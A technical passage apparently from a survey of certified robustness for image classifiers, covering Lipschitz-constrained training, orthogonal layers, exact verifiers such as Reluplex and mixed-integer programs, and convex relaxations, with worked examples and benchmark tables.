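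At x = 1 in the example network, the two units would switch after changes of 1 and 0.5, so d_B = 0.5. The slope is zero, so d_D is infinite and the certificate is again 0.5. Croce and colleagues can improve this result by also checking the region across the nearest edge. Here that region runs from 0 to 0.5 and has g(x) = x, so the decision boundary is at x = 0, a distance of 1 away. The next edge is also at a distance of 1, so no decision boundary can be closer, and the method recovers the true radius. Real networks have an enormous number of regions, and Croce and colleagues checked at most five neighbours.

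The approach is limited by the small size of the regions in normally trained networks. With one hidden layer of 1,024 units and ordinary training, the method found the exact ℓ2 distance for 0.02% of MNIST test images, 0.37% of Fashion-MNIST clothing images and 1.12% of German traffic signs. Croce and colleagues therefore trained networks with a penalty that applies whenever d_B or d_D falls below a target value at a training image, with d_D counted as negative if the image is misclassified. This raised the share of exact results on traffic signs to 99.97%, and test error fell from 12.3% to 11.2%. The share rose to 11% on Fashion-MNIST but only to 0.2% on MNIST.

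After the same kind of training, a network with ten hidden layers still gave exact results for 95% of the traffic signs, so depth alone did not prevent exact results. Convolutional networks did not benefit in this way and gave exact results for at most 0.09% of images on any of the three datasets.

When the method gives only a lower bound, that bound can be much weaker than what other methods prove. On an MNIST network trained with the penalty, the average certified ℓ2 radius was 0.22 from the starting region and 0.29 with neighbouring regions, while Kolter and Wong's convex method certified 0.69. All three gave 0.69 on the traffic-sign network. Croce and colleagues also found that accounting for the limits on pixel values increased their lower bounds by 20% on average.

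The exact distances also provide a check on attacks. Croce and colleagues compared them with the lengths of the changes found by Carlini and Wagner's ℓ2 attack on 12,596 traffic signs. The attack's change was at least 10% longer than necessary for 2,330 signs, and at least 20% longer for 1,145. The attack took 16,327 seconds, almost ten times as long as the exact method.

The effect of adversarial training on the size of these certificates is less clear. Hein and Andriushchenko found that it made them larger on MNIST, and Weng and colleagues saw the average Fast-Lip radius of a three-layer MNIST network rise from 0.012 to 0.116 in the ℓ∞ norm. In the ℓ2 norm, Croce and colleagues found that adversarial training often increased the size of the change an attack needed but almost never increased the certified radius. On one MNIST network, the attack distance rose from 0.98 to 1.23 while the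 certified radius fell from 0.34 to 0.25. The three experiments used different norms, bounds and training settings, so they do not directly contradict each other, but a user cannot assume that a network trained against attacks will be easier to certify.

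## Training networks with a limited Lipschitz constant

A certificate based on the margin and the local gradient grows when the predicted class has a larger lead, or when that lead changes more slowly with the input. Cross-entropy already rewards a large lead, so Hein and Andriushchenko added a penalty on how fast the lead changes, which they called the Cross-Lipschitz regulariser.

### Penalising differences between class gradients

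For n training inputs x_1, …, x_n and K classes, the regulariser is

Ω(f) = 1/(nK²) · Σ_i Σ_l Σ_m ‖∇f_l(x_i) − ∇f_m(x_i)‖²,

where i runs over the training inputs and l and m each run over the classes. Training minimises the average cross-entropy plus λΩ(f), and λ sets the weight of the penalty.

Like the certificate, the penalty uses differences between scores because only these differences affect the decision. Penalizing each score's gradient separately would also suppress slopes that all the scores share, which would restrict the network without making it more robust.

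Ω measures slopes only at the training inputs, while Theorem 2.1 depends on the slopes throughout a ball around each input. A low Ω therefore does not guarantee robustness by itself, and Hein and Andriushchenko still had to compute the certificates after training.

The experiments compared the penalty with weight decay and dropout on networks with one hidden layer. On MNIST, the penalty increased both the certified radii and the size of the changes needed for an attack to succeed, with similar or lower test error. For one image of a 1, the attack needed an ℓ2 change of 2.6, compared with 1.2 under weight decay and 1.1 under dropout. The network classified the altered image as an 8, which was reasonable because the image looked like something between a 1 and an 8.

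On CIFAR-10, when the training set included randomly rotated, cropped and mirrored images, the penalty gave good test error and made attacks harder, but the certified radii were not significantly larger. Hein and Andriushchenko suspect that one hidden layer is too simple for this dataset. On German traffic signs, dropout gave much better test error than the penalty and only slightly smaller certified radii.

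They also trained a 32-layer residual network on CIFAR-10. A residual network adds the output of each block of layers to the block's input. With the penalty, attacks needed changes two to three times as large as with weight decay or dropout. Test error was slightly worse, and training took ten times as long. This network had no certificate, so a stronger attack might have found smaller changes that fooled it.

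### Why the product of layer constants is usually loose

Multiplying the Lipschitz constants of a deep network's layers gives a global Lipschitz constant, and therefore a robustness guarantee. Hein and Andriushchenko thought it obvious that such guarantees would be too loose to be useful for deep networks. They were right about ordinary networks, and a small example shows why.

Suppose one layer multiplies the first input value by 10 and the second by 0.1, and the next layer does the reverse. Each layer has an operator norm of 10, so the product of the norms is 100. But together the two layers return every input unchanged, so their true Lipschitz constant is 1. The product equals the true constant only if the direction that one layer stretches most is also the direction that the next layer stretches most. In ordinary networks these directions rarely match, and the error multiplies with every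 layer.

An orthogonal matrix rotates or reflects its input without changing its length, so it stretches all directions equally. A stack of orthogonal layers therefore has a Lipschitz constant of exactly 1, equal to the product of the layers' norms. With nonlinear units between the layers, the product can still be larger than the network's Lipschitz constant.

### Parseval networks

Cisse, Bojanowski and colleagues (2017), in *Parseval Networks*, kept every weight matrix W close to orthogonal during training. After each ordinary training step, they applied the correction

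W ← (1 + β)W − βWWᵀW.

The singular values of a matrix are the factors by which it stretches its principal directions. The correction changes each singular value s to s + βs(1 − s²), which moves it toward 1. The CIFAR experiments use β = 0.0003, so each correction is tiny and the matrices are only approximately orthogonal.

Residual blocks need a further change. If the block and the direct connection around it each have a constant of 1, their sum can have a constant of 2, and ten such blocks in a row give a bound of 1,024. To keep the bound at 1, Cisse and colleagues replaced the sum with a weighted average whose weights the network learns.

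Clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 was 96.3%, compared with 95.6% for an ordinary network. On CIFAR-100, a similar dataset with 100 classes, accuracy was 55.4% under an attack that changed each image by about 1% of its Euclidean norm, compared with 44.6% for an ordinary network. However, the attack took only one gradient step, and the paper reports no certified accuracy.

Parseval networks lost their advantage under a stronger attack. In *Lipschitz-Margin Training*, Tsuzuku, Sato and Sugiyama (2018) ran Carlini and Wagner's attack for 100 steps on networks that read house numbers in photographs. At a change of 0.5, a Parseval network kept 17.9% accuracy and a network with plain weight decay kept 21.0%. They attribute this to batch normalisation, a common layer that rescales each channel of values. If a weight matrix has norm 1 and the next layer multiplies its output by 20, the two together have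 a Lipschitz constant of 20. A bound on the whole network must therefore account for every component, including batch normalisation.

### Lipschitz-margin training

Tsuzuku and colleagues compute an upper bound L on the Lipschitz constant of the whole network, including batch normalisation and pooling, and use it in the loss. The user chooses a radius c, and during training the method adds √2 · c · L to every score except that of the correct class. A low loss then requires a margin above √2 · c · L, which training can achieve by raising the margin or lowering L. If c is too large, the loss is lowest for a constant function, which is useless as a classifier.

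The factor √2 arises because L limits the change in the whole list of scores. An attack lowers the winning score by a and raises a rival's by b, where a² + b² is at most (L‖δ‖)². The lead shrinks most when a and b are equal, and it then shrinks by √2 · L‖δ‖. The certified radius is therefore

margin / (√2 · L).

To estimate the norm of a layer, the method repeatedly passes a vector through the layer and back, which turns the vector towards the direction of greatest stretch. One repetition per training step is enough, because each step starts with the vector from the previous one. This takes about as much computation as one extra image in the batch. The estimate approaches the norm from below, but a certificate requires an upper bound, so Tsuzuku and colleagues add an error term. When they start from 128 random vectors, the probability that this term is too small is below 10⁻¹². The norm can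 also be found by computing the singular values directly.

Lipschitz-margin training made the product a tighter bound. On an ordinary MNIST network, the bound was about 40 times the steepest gradient that Tsuzuku and colleagues could find. After the training, it was 1.42 times the steepest gradient found. Both ratios may overstate how loose the bounds are, because the true constant may exceed the steepest gradient found. The median certified ℓ2 radius rose from 0.012 to 1.02, which is larger than the median perturbation (0.97) with which an attack fooled the ordinary network.

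The certificates were weaker in the ℓ∞ norm. A radius of 1.02 in the ℓ2 norm guarantees only 0.036 in the ℓ∞ norm, while Kolter and Wong had certified more than 94% of the images at 0.1 with the same network design. Lipschitz-margin training had the advantage of also working on larger networks. On the house numbers, a 16-layer residual network had a median certified radius above 0.029 and a clean accuracy of 96.4%, compared with 98.3% under weight decay. A modified version reached 0.08, but its accuracy fell to 86%.

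### The objection that such networks cannot bend enough

These radii are far below what the data would allow. Huster, Chiang and Chadha (2018) prove in *Limitations of the Lipschitz constant as a defense against adversarial examples* that if examples of different classes are always more than c apart, some function with Lipschitz constant 2/c classifies them all correctly with a radius of c/2. In MNIST, 95% of images are at an ℓ2 distance of at least 4.06 from the nearest image of another digit, which would allow them a radius of about 2. The function in the proof would probably do badly on new images, but it shows that a small Lipschitz constant does not in itself rule out a good classifier.

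Huster and colleagues trace the problem to the product of layer norms. Their example is |x|, which has a Lipschitz constant of 1. A ReLU network can compute it as max(0, x) + max(0, −x). In the ℓ∞ norm, the operator norm of a matrix is the largest sum of absolute weights in any row, which is 1 for the first layer and 2 for the second. The product is 2, twice the true constant.

They prove that no ReLU network, however deep, can compute |x| with a product below 2. The proof uses the sum of the total change in a function's slope along a line and the absolute slopes at the two ends. For |x|, this sum is 2 + 1 + 1 = 4. For a ReLU network whose product is k, it is at most 2k, so k must be at least 2. Every further bend raises the required product. The sine function also has a slope of at most 1, but no finite k is enough to approximate it along the whole line.

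A network trained to keep the product small therefore has to give up some of its nonlinearity. Huster and colleagues saw this on MNIST with 500 hidden units. A stronger penalty on the product lowered clean accuracy and, beyond some point, no longer enlarged the certified region, even on the training images. Adding layers helped only a little. The poor training results suggest that the networks were too inflexible rather than overfitted.

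### The reply: sort values instead of discarding them

Anil, Lucas and Grosse (2018), in *Sorting Out Lipschitz Function Approximation*, traced the difficulty of training expressive networks under a tight Lipschitz limit to the ReLU. They considered networks whose weight matrices have an ℓ2 norm of at most 1 and whose activation functions are increasing, have a slope of at most 1 and act on one value at a time. They proved that such a network computes a linear function if its gradient has length 1 almost everywhere. No layer can lengthen the gradient as it passes backwards, so every layer has to preserve its length. A ReLU does this only when its input is positive, and a network whose ReLUs are all active is linear. In experiments, ReLU networks under a tight limit kept most of their units active and lost much of their ability to compute nonlinear functions.

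Anil and colleagues replaced the ReLU with MaxMin, which takes two values and outputs them with the larger first. Sorting only changes the order of the values, so it preserves the length of the gradient. MaxMin also solves the problem of |x|. The first layer turns x into the pair (x/√2, −x/√2), MaxMin sorts it into (|x|/√2, −|x|/√2), and the last layer takes the difference and divides it by √2. Both layers have an ℓ2 norm of 1, so the product of the norms is 1 and the bound is exact.

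Anil and colleagues combined MaxMin with weight matrices whose singular values all equal 1. Parseval training applies only one small correction per step, while their method repeats a similar correction two or three times in each pass and at least 15 times at the end of training. They also prove that, with suitable limits on the weights, sorting networks can approximate any function with a Lipschitz constant of 1. *Approximation theory for 1-Lipschitz ResNets* (2025) proves a comparable result for residual networks. These theorems answer the objection in principle, but they do not guarantee that training will find the right function or that a network of practical size can represent it.

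In ReLU form, the example network g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) has layer norms whose product is 2, which certifies a radius of 0.25 at x = 1. Two MaxMin steps can compute the same function, as min(max(x, 0), 0.5), with layers of norm 1. This lowers the Lipschitz bound to 1 and leaves the margin at 0.5, so the certified radius rises to 0.5. The true radius is 1, but no global constant can close this gap, however g is written, because g has slope 1 between 0 and 0.5.

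Training can close the gap between the certificate and the true radius by choosing a different function. The function f(x) = x assigns every input to the same class as g and also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, but its margin at x = 1 is 1, so the certificate equals the true radius. Later methods therefore train for a large margin under a fixed limit on the Lipschitz constant.

### Orthogonal convolutions and residual blocks

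Image classifiers rely on convolutions, which apply a small filter at overlapping positions. Making the filter's weight matrix orthogonal does not make the whole convolution orthogonal, and much of the work after 2018 addressed this problem.

LiResNet, which Kai Hu and four co-authors introduced in 2023, does not use exactly orthogonal layers. *A Recipe for Improved Certifiable Robustness* (Hu, Leino and colleagues, 2024) describes LiResNet's basic block as x + conv(x), with no nonlinear unit. The block is therefore linear, so one can compute its norm directly instead of adding the norms of its two parts. If conv(x) were −0.5x, for example, the block's Lipschitz constant would be 0.5, but adding the norms would give 1.5. As in Lipschitz-margin training, training keeps the bound for the whole network small by including it in the loss.

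LiResNet made deeper networks practical, but the gains became small beyond about a dozen blocks, and the network could not even overfit the CIFAR-10 training images. Hu, Leino and colleagues suggest that any remaining looseness in the blocks multiplies with depth and makes the network too smooth.

BRONet enforces exact orthogonality. Lai, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *Enhancing Certified Robustness via Block Reflector Orthogonal Layers and Logit Annealing Loss*, build each weight matrix from an unrestricted matrix V by the formula

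W = I − 2V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ,

where I is the identity matrix. W reverses the directions that the columns of V span and leaves all perpendicular directions alone, so it is a reflection and preserves length. If V is the single column (1, 1), for instance, W turns (a, b) into (−b, −a). Training adjusts V freely, and W is orthogonal whatever V becomes, as long as the columns of V are independent.

For convolutions, BRONet applies a Fourier transform, which splits an image into spatial frequencies. A convolution that wraps around the edges of the image then becomes a separate matrix multiplication at each frequency, and BRONet's formula can make each matrix orthogonal. Two earlier methods, SOC and LOT, approximate an orthogonal convolution iteratively, and stopping too early can leave a Lipschitz constant above 1. BRONet doesn't need this approximation, although a single one of its layers cannot represent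 every orthogonal matrix.

Lai and colleagues also changed the loss. A network with a small Lipschitz constant cannot give every image a large margin, so their loss reduces the weight of images whose margin is already large. Together, their changes raised certified accuracy at radius 36/255 from 35.3% to 37.6% on ImageNet, a collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. The new loss contributed 1.3 points and the orthogonal layers contributed 0.5.

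### LipNeXt: rotations and shifts

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson (2026), in *LipNeXt*, removed convolutions altogether and trained the orthogonal matrices directly. An ordinary training step adds a correction to a matrix, which would destroy its orthogonality. LipNeXt multiplies the matrix by a rotation instead:

X ← X · exp(A), with Aᵀ = −A.

The exponential of such a matrix A is always a rotation, so X stays orthogonal. Computing the exponential exactly is slow, but training steps are small, and I + A + A²/2 is close enough for the smallest ones. Larger steps use more terms. The approximation errors accumulate, so the method replaces X with the nearest orthogonal matrix after each pass through the training data.

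These matrices mix the channels at each position but do not connect neighbouring positions. LipNeXt connects them by moving some channels one position up, down, left or right. Values that leave one edge re-enter at the opposite edge, so a shift only rearranges values and preserves length. By default, a sixteenth of the channels moves in each direction. Without any shifts, clean accuracy on CIFAR-10 fell from 85.0% to 62.2%.

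Hu, Hu and Fredrikson justify the design with a theorem that a single-channel convolution with wraparound edges preserves all distances only if its filter has exactly one nonzero entry, equal to 1 or −1. Such a filter shifts the image and may change its sign. The printed proof skips a step, and the theorem fails for filters as wide as the image. For example, the filter (½, ½, ½, −½) preserves distances on a ring of four pixels. The theorem does hold for the small filters that networks normally use. The certificates do not depend on it, because shifts preserve length whether or not other filters do.

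The nonlinear step takes the absolute value of three quarters of the channels and leaves the rest unchanged. If it took the absolute value of half the channels, it would equal MaxMin up to a rotation before and after it. A final pooling layer, which also has a Lipschitz constant of 1, computes the length of each channel over all positions.

### One forward pass per certificate

Because L is a global constant, the user computes it only once. Certifying an image then takes one ordinary pass through the network and a division of the margin by √2 · L. With L = 1, any image whose margin exceeds 0.2 has a certified ℓ2 radius of at least 36/255, or about 0.14, the smallest of the three radii commonly used in this line of work.

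The table gives results on CIFAR-10 without extra training data, as Lai and colleagues and the LipNeXt paper list them. Cayley (2021) is an orthogonal convolution. AOL (2022) and SLL (2023) keep each layer's Lipschitz constant at or below 1 without making the layer exactly orthogonal.

| Network | Parameters (millions) | Clean accuracy | Certified at 36/255 | Certified at 72/255 | Certified at 108/255 |
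|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cayley | 21 | 74.6% | 61.4% | 46.4% | 32.1% |
| AOL | 136 | 71.6% | 64.0% | 56.4% | 49.0% |
| SLL | 236 | 73.3% | 64.8% | 55.7% | 47.1% |
| LiResNet | 83 | 81.0% | 69.8% | 56.3% | 42.9% |
| BRONet | 68 | 81.6% | 70.6% | 57.2% | 42.5% |
| LipNeXt, smaller | 64 | 81.5% | 71.2% | 59.2% | 45.9% |
| LipNeXt, larger | 256 | 85.0% | 73.2% | 58.8% | 43.3% |

The smaller LipNeXt is about the size of BRONet and has almost the same clean accuracy, so its higher certified accuracy does not come from extra parameters. At radius 108/255, AOL and SLL still have higher certified accuracy than both LipNeXt networks, but their clean accuracy is much lower. The LipNeXt paper mentions only AOL as an exception. Published figures for the same method can differ. Hu, Leino and colleagues list 51.3% for SLL at this radius, not 47.1%.

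LipNeXt's simpler operations matter more on ImageNet. On eight H100 processors, a version with one billion parameters took 8.9 minutes per pass through the training data, while BRONet, with 86 million parameters, took 10.5 minutes. BRONet can't use fast low-precision arithmetic because its Fourier transforms need complex numbers. The next table compares the networks trained without extra data.

| Network | Parameters | Clean accuracy, model for 36/255 | Certified at 36/255 | Clean accuracy, model for 1 | Certified at 1 |
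|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiResNet | 51 million | 45.6% | 35.0% | 18.8% | 14.2% |
| BRONet | 86 million | 49.3% | 37.6% | not reported | not reported |
| LipNeXt | 1 billion | 55.9% | 40.3% | 40.2% | 21.1% |
| LipNeXt | 2 billion | 57.0% | 41.2% | 41.0% | 22.4% |

Hu, Hu and Fredrikson trained a separate LipNeXt model for each radius, so the 57.0% clean accuracy and the 22.4% certified accuracy at radius 1 come from different networks. At radius 36/255, the largest LipNeXt has a certified accuracy 3.6 points higher than BRONet's, but it also has more than twenty times as many parameters. When Lai and colleagues added two million generated images to BRONet's training data, it reached 40.7%, half a point below the largest LipNeXt.

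## Certifying a trained network by exact search or convex relaxation

Certifying a network built with a small Lipschitz constant takes almost no extra computation, but users often have to certify networks trained without such a limit. A ReLU network can be certified in two main ways. An exact search goes through the combinations of active and inactive units, while a convex relaxation searches a larger but simpler set of outputs. The most effective exact verifiers now use relaxations inside the search.

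### One linear problem for each pattern of units

Once we fix which ReLUs are active, every score is a linear function of the input. Each active unit's sum must be positive and each inactive unit's sum must be negative. These conditions are linear inequalities, and so are the limits of an ℓ∞ ball. Finding the smallest lead of the predicted class over a rival therefore means minimising a linear function under linear inequalities. Standard software solves such linear programs quickly. If the smallest lead is positive for every pattern and every rival, the input is safe. Otherwise the solver returns a harmful change.

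For the example network g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) at x = 1 with a radius of 0.9, the altered input lies between 0.1 and 1.9, so the first unit is always active and only the second needs two cases. If the second unit is active, g is 0.5. If it is inactive, g equals x, which is at least 0.1. Since g is positive in both cases, the decision is safe. The same argument works for every radius below 1, the true safe radius.

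The n units that may switch can produce up to 2ⁿ patterns, or about 10⁹⁰ for 300 units. A practical verifier has to rule out most of them without checking each one.

*Reluplex* (Katz, Barrett and colleagues, 2017) did this by delaying the choice of whether each ReLU is active or inactive. Its verifier extends the simplex method, which solves linear programs by repeatedly adjusting variables that violate their limits. It gives each ReLU one variable for its input and one for its output, and at first allows the output to differ from the ReLU of the input. It then repairs a mismatched pair by changing one of the two variables, which may push other variables out of their limits, and repairs those in turn. It splits the problem into an active and an inactive case only after repairing the same pair five times. Each split also narrows the limits on other units. Katz and colleagues often found that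 splitting on about 10% of the ReLUs fixed the state of the rest.

They tested Reluplex on 45 networks from a prototype collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. Each network has five inputs and 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers, whereas earlier dedicated verifiers had handled 10 to 20 hidden units. For 42 of the networks, they proved that the advice is never "clear of conflict" in certain situations with another aircraft directly ahead. In another test they found an input for which a network disagreed with the lookup table it was meant to replace. Robustness proofs became much slower as the radius grew. For one input, the proof took 6 seconds at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.01 and about four hours at 0.1. (Reluplex uses ordinary floating-point arithmetic, so rounding errors could in principle invalidate a proof.)

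### Why no verifier is fast on every network

Katz and colleagues also prove that the underlying problem is NP-complete. The problem is to decide whether some input within given linear limits produces outputs within given linear limits. A "yes" is easy to check by running the network on that input. To show that finding the answer is hard, they translate 3-SAT, a standard hard problem in logic, into a network. A 3-SAT formula is a list of clauses with three parts each, and the task is to choose true or false for every variable so that each clause has at least one true part. With 1 for true and 0 for false, the expression

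1 − max(0, 1 − (q₁ + q₂ + q₃))

equals 1 if at least one part is true and 0 if none is. The network adds up these values for all n clauses, so its output can reach n only if the formula has a solution.

This argument needs inputs that are exactly or nearly 0 or 1, and the printed proof has a slip here. For a small number e, it requires max(0, e − x) + max(0, x − 1 + e) to lie between 0 and e, but x = 0.5 gives 0, which meets the requirement. The theorem still holds, because the proof can instead require max(0, 0.5 − x) + max(0, x − 0.5) to equal 0.5. For x between 0 and 1, this happens only at x = 0 and x = 1.

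A single altered input that the network misclassifies is a short proof that the network is not robust, but no one knows a form of proof that is equally short for every robust network. However, the theorem is about the worst case, and some large networks are easy to certify.

### The mixed-integer formulation

Tjeng and colleagues handed the search to a general solver for mixed-integer programs, which are linear programs in which some variables must be whole numbers. Suppose that the sum z entering a ReLU can lie anywhere between a negative limit l and a positive limit u. Such a unit is unstable, because it may be active or inactive within the ball. Its output y then satisfies

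y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u·a, y ≤ z − l(1 − a), where a is 0 or 1.

If a = 1, the second and fourth inequalities force y = z. If a = 0, the first and third force y = 0. A unit whose limits have the same sign is stable and doesn't need the variable a.

The limits l and u largely determine the verifier's speed. Tjeng and colleagues first compute rough limits by interval arithmetic, which carries a lower and an upper limit through each layer, then refine them with linear programs only for units whose state is still undetermined. On one MNIST network this took 3.5 seconds per image on average. The time rose to 58 seconds when they computed the limits for all valid images instead of only those in the ball, and to more than an hour when they gave each unit a single symmetric limit instead of separate l and u. On small networks, their verifier was 100 to 1,000 times as fast as Reluplex in the ℓ∞ norm.

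### The triangle relaxation

If a may take any value between 0 and 1, the mixed-integer program becomes an ordinary linear program. Eliminating a from the inequalities leaves

y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y ≤ u(z − l)/(u − l).

On a plot of y against z, these lines enclose a triangle with corners at (l, 0), (0, 0) and (u, u). The true ReLU follows the two lower edges, while the relaxation also allows every point inside the triangle and on its top edge. Because the relaxation allows everything the true network does and more, its smallest lead is never larger than the true one, so a positive value is a certificate.

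For the example network, consider a radius ε between 0.5 and 1. The first unit is active and outputs x. The sum entering the second unit lies between l = 0.5 − ε and u = 0.5 + ε, so the unit is unstable. Its output is at most

(0.5 + ε)(x − 1 + ε)/(2ε).

Subtracting this from x gives a linear lower bound on g, so the bound is smallest at one end of the range. It is 0.5 at x = 1 + ε and 1 − ε at x = 1 − ε, the smaller value. The triangle relaxation therefore proves that the margin is at least 1 − ε and certifies every radius below 1. Its bound is tight here because it accounts for how the second unit's output depends on x, which the local Lipschitz bound did not, so that bound certified radii only up to 0.5.

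### A bound from one backward pass

Certifying a network by linear programming requires solving one program for every image and rival class, with a variable for each unit, which is too slow to repeat throughout training. Wong and Kolter (2017), in *Provable Defenses against Adversarial Examples via the Convex Outer Adversarial Polytope*, use the program's dual instead of solving the program itself. The dual of a minimisation problem is a maximisation problem in which every feasible solution gives a lower bound on the original minimum. They choose one feasible solution by a formula and evaluate it in a single backward pass through the network.

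The pass starts with the output weights of the lead and moves back through the layers, much like a gradient computation. At each ReLU it multiplies the weight by 1 if the unit is always active, by 0 if it is always inactive, and by u/(u − l) if it is unstable. The weights at the input define a linear function. The lower bound on the lead is this function's value at x, minus ε times the sum of its absolute weights, minus a penalty for each unstable unit that lowers the lead.

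In the example network at ε = 0.8, the second unit has limits −0.3 and 1.3, so its factor is 1.3/1.6 = 0.8125. The weight arriving at the input is 1 − 0.8125 = 0.1875. The linear function equals 0.594 at x = 1. Subtracting 0.8 × 0.1875 = 0.15 for the change in the input and 0.3 × 0.8125 = 0.244 for the unstable unit leaves 0.2. This equals 1 − ε, so the shortcut is as good as the full linear program here, though it can be worse in general.

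The same method computes the bounds l and u for each layer in turn. This step takes the most computation because it requires a pass for every input value and one for every unstable unit.

Wong and Kolter train with the bound by computing the correct class's worst-case lead over each rival class and using these numbers in the loss in place of the actual scores. They prove that this loss is at least as large as the ordinary loss after any allowed change to the input. Every step of the calculation is differentiable, so ordinary gradient training can reduce this loss. Training a small convolutional network on MNIST took about five hours and between 100 and 1,000 times as much computation as normal training.

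### Semidefinite bounds

Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Certified Defenses against Adversarial Examples*, developed a different relaxation at about the same time. Like Hein and Andriushchenko, they bound the gradient of the lead over the whole ball, but for ℓ∞ changes. In a network with one hidden layer, let W contain the input weights and v the differences between the two classes' output weights. The size of the gradient is then at most

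the maximum of tᵀ Wᵀ diag(v) s, with every s between 0 and 1 and every t between −1 and 1.

The numbers s are the slopes of the units, and t holds the signs that turn the expression into a sum of absolute values. Because the slopes may vary freely regardless of the input, this is a global constant that the user computes once for each pair of classes.

The maximum is hard to find, but the expression being maximized depends only on products of pairs of variables. Raghunathan and colleagues collect these products in a matrix P. When P comes from actual values of s and t, it has rank one and is positive semidefinite, meaning that it has no negative eigenvalues. They drop the rank condition, which leaves a semidefinite program, a convex problem that standard software can solve. For training, they use the program's dual, which requires computing only the largest eigenvalue of a matrix.

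On the example network, this method gives a maximum slope of 1, so the certified radius is 0.5/1 = 0.5. This is twice the radius that the product of layer norms gives, and the largest that any global constant can give.

Papers on relaxations usually report a certified error, which is 100% minus the certified accuracy. The table shows the errors on MNIST at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1.

| Network and training | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified error |
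|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional, ordinary training | 1.07% | 81.68% | 100% |
| Convolutional, dual linear bound | 1.80% | 4.11% | 5.82% |
| One hidden layer, semidefinite bound | 4.2% | 15% | 35% |
| One hidden layer, dual linear bound | not reported | 22% | 26% |

The gap between 5.82% and 35% mostly reflects the network design, because the semidefinite method handled only networks with one hidden layer. With the same design, the network trained with the dual bound had the better certificate but the higher error under attack. Each bound was almost useless on a network trained with the other, since the upper limit on error was 99% when the dual bound was applied to the semidefinite network and 93% when the semidefinite bound was applied to the dual network.

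Wong and Kolter's training lowered clean accuracy slightly on MNIST but substantially on harder data. On Fashion-MNIST, it raised the clean error from 9.4% to 21.7%, with a certified error of 34.5% at the same radius.

In a second paper, Raghunathan, Steinhardt and Liang (2018), in *Semidefinite relaxations for certifying robustness to adversarial examples*, extended the approach to any number of layers. They describe the ReLU exactly by three conditions:

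y ≥ 0, y ≥ z, y(y − z) = 0.

The last condition makes y equal to either 0 or z. Its terms are all products of two variables, so the rank condition can be dropped as before.

For a single unit, the semidefinite relaxation is looser than the triangle. On the example network at ε = 0.8, it proves a margin of 0.18 instead of 0.2. It can be tighter when several units depend on the same inputs. Suppose two inputs x₁ and x₂ lie between −1 and 1, and we want the largest value of max(0, x₁ + x₂) + max(0, x₁ − x₂). The true maximum is 2. The triangle relaxation treats the units separately and gives 3, because it lets each output lie on the top edge of its own triangle. The semidefinite relaxation gives 1 + √2, or about 2.41, because the matrix P constrains the two units jointly.

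Raghunathan and colleagues report that their semidefinite relaxation gave the first useful relaxation-based certificate for a moderately large, adversarially trained MNIST network, at a radius of 0.1. On networks trained for one other relaxation, it gave better certificates than that relaxation did. However, semidefinite programs take much longer to solve than linear bounds take to compute, which has limited their use on large networks.

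### What exact search found on these networks

Tjeng and colleagues ran their exact verifier on MNIST networks trained in these ways, again at an ℓ∞ radius of 0.1. The last column gives the true robust error, which is 100% minus the true robust accuracy. The entry is a range if the solver reached its 20-minute limit on some images.

| Training and design | ReLUs | Unstable ReLUs, average | Time per image | True robust error |
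|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dual bound, small convolutional | 4,804 | 121 | 3.5 s | 4.38% |
| Dual bound, large convolutional | 48,064 | 312 | 46 s | 2.73–2.74% |
| Adversarial, small convolutional | 4,804 | 546 | 136 s | 4.21–7.21% |
| Adversarial, two hidden layers | 400 | 55 | 3.7 s | 9.74% |
| Semidefinite bound, one hidden layer | 500 | 298 | 312 s | 14.36–30.81% |

The dual bound had certified an error of at most 5.82% for the first network, so it failed to certify about 1.4% of the images even though they were safe. The exact verifier's running time depends more on the number of unstable units than on the total number. The network with 500 ReLUs took almost seven times as long per image as the one with 48,064. Training with the dual bound evidently leaves few units unstable, which also speeds up exact verification.

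The adversarially trained convolutional network had a clean error of 0.96%, about half that of the first network. Its true robust error may also be slightly lower, but the experiment left too many images undecided to tell.

The largest network in the study had 107,496 units and was checked on CIFAR-10 images for changes of up to 8/255. The solver ran out of time on only 0.31% of the images. But this network misclassified 73% of unaltered images, so its size overstates how large a useful classifier exact search could handle.

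### Linear bounds without a solver

Fast-Lin, the companion of the Fast-Lip algorithm, and a later method called CROWN bound each unstable ReLU with just two lines. The upper line is the top edge of the triangle, and the lower line passes through zero with a slope between 0 and 1. Each unit is then bounded above and below by linear functions of the previous layer, and substituting backwards to the input gives linear bounds on the lead. The minimum of a linear function over a ball has a simple formula, so the user needs no solver.

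Fast-Lin gives the lower line the same slope as the upper one, u/(u − l), as does Wong and Kolter's fixed choice. CROWN can choose the slope separately for each unit, usually 0 or 1. No fixed choice is always best. If z lies between −1 and 1, the smallest value of max(0, z) is 0, and a slope of 0 proves this, while a slope of 1 gives only −1. The smallest value of max(0, z) − z is also 0, but here a slope of 1 proves it and a slope of 0 gives only −1. The triangle relaxation keeps both lower edges, so it gives 0 in both cases.

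### How far relaxations can go

No method that relaxes each ReLU on its own can be more precise than the triangle relaxation with the same bounds l and u, because the triangle is the smallest convex set that contains the ReLU's graph between those bounds. Salman and four co-authors established this for a wide range of methods in 2019 and called it a convex relaxation barrier. *Expressivity of ReLU-Networks under Convex Relaxations* (Baader, Müller and colleagues, 2023) recounts that Salman's group found a substantial gap between certified accuracy and accuracy under attack on many networks, even with the triangle relaxation.

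That finding concerns particular trained networks. Another network might compute the same function and be easier to bound, and Baader and colleagues asked when such a network exists. They call a relaxation precise for a network if it gives exactly the smallest and largest output for every box of inputs, where a box is any set that limits each input value separately.

If a function of one input is convex or concave on an interval and consists of finitely many linear pieces there, a network with one hidden layer and a direct linear term can represent it so that the triangle relaxation is precise. The example network meets this condition for radii below 1, where g(x) = x − max(0, x − 0.5) is concave, which is why the relaxation gave the exact margin.

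At a radius of 1.5, both units are unstable and g is no longer concave on the whole range. The relaxation gives a minimum of −1/3, although the true minimum is 0. Rewriting g as 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − max(0, x)) restores precision, because Baader and colleagues prove that every increasing or decreasing continuous piecewise linear function also has a suitable network.

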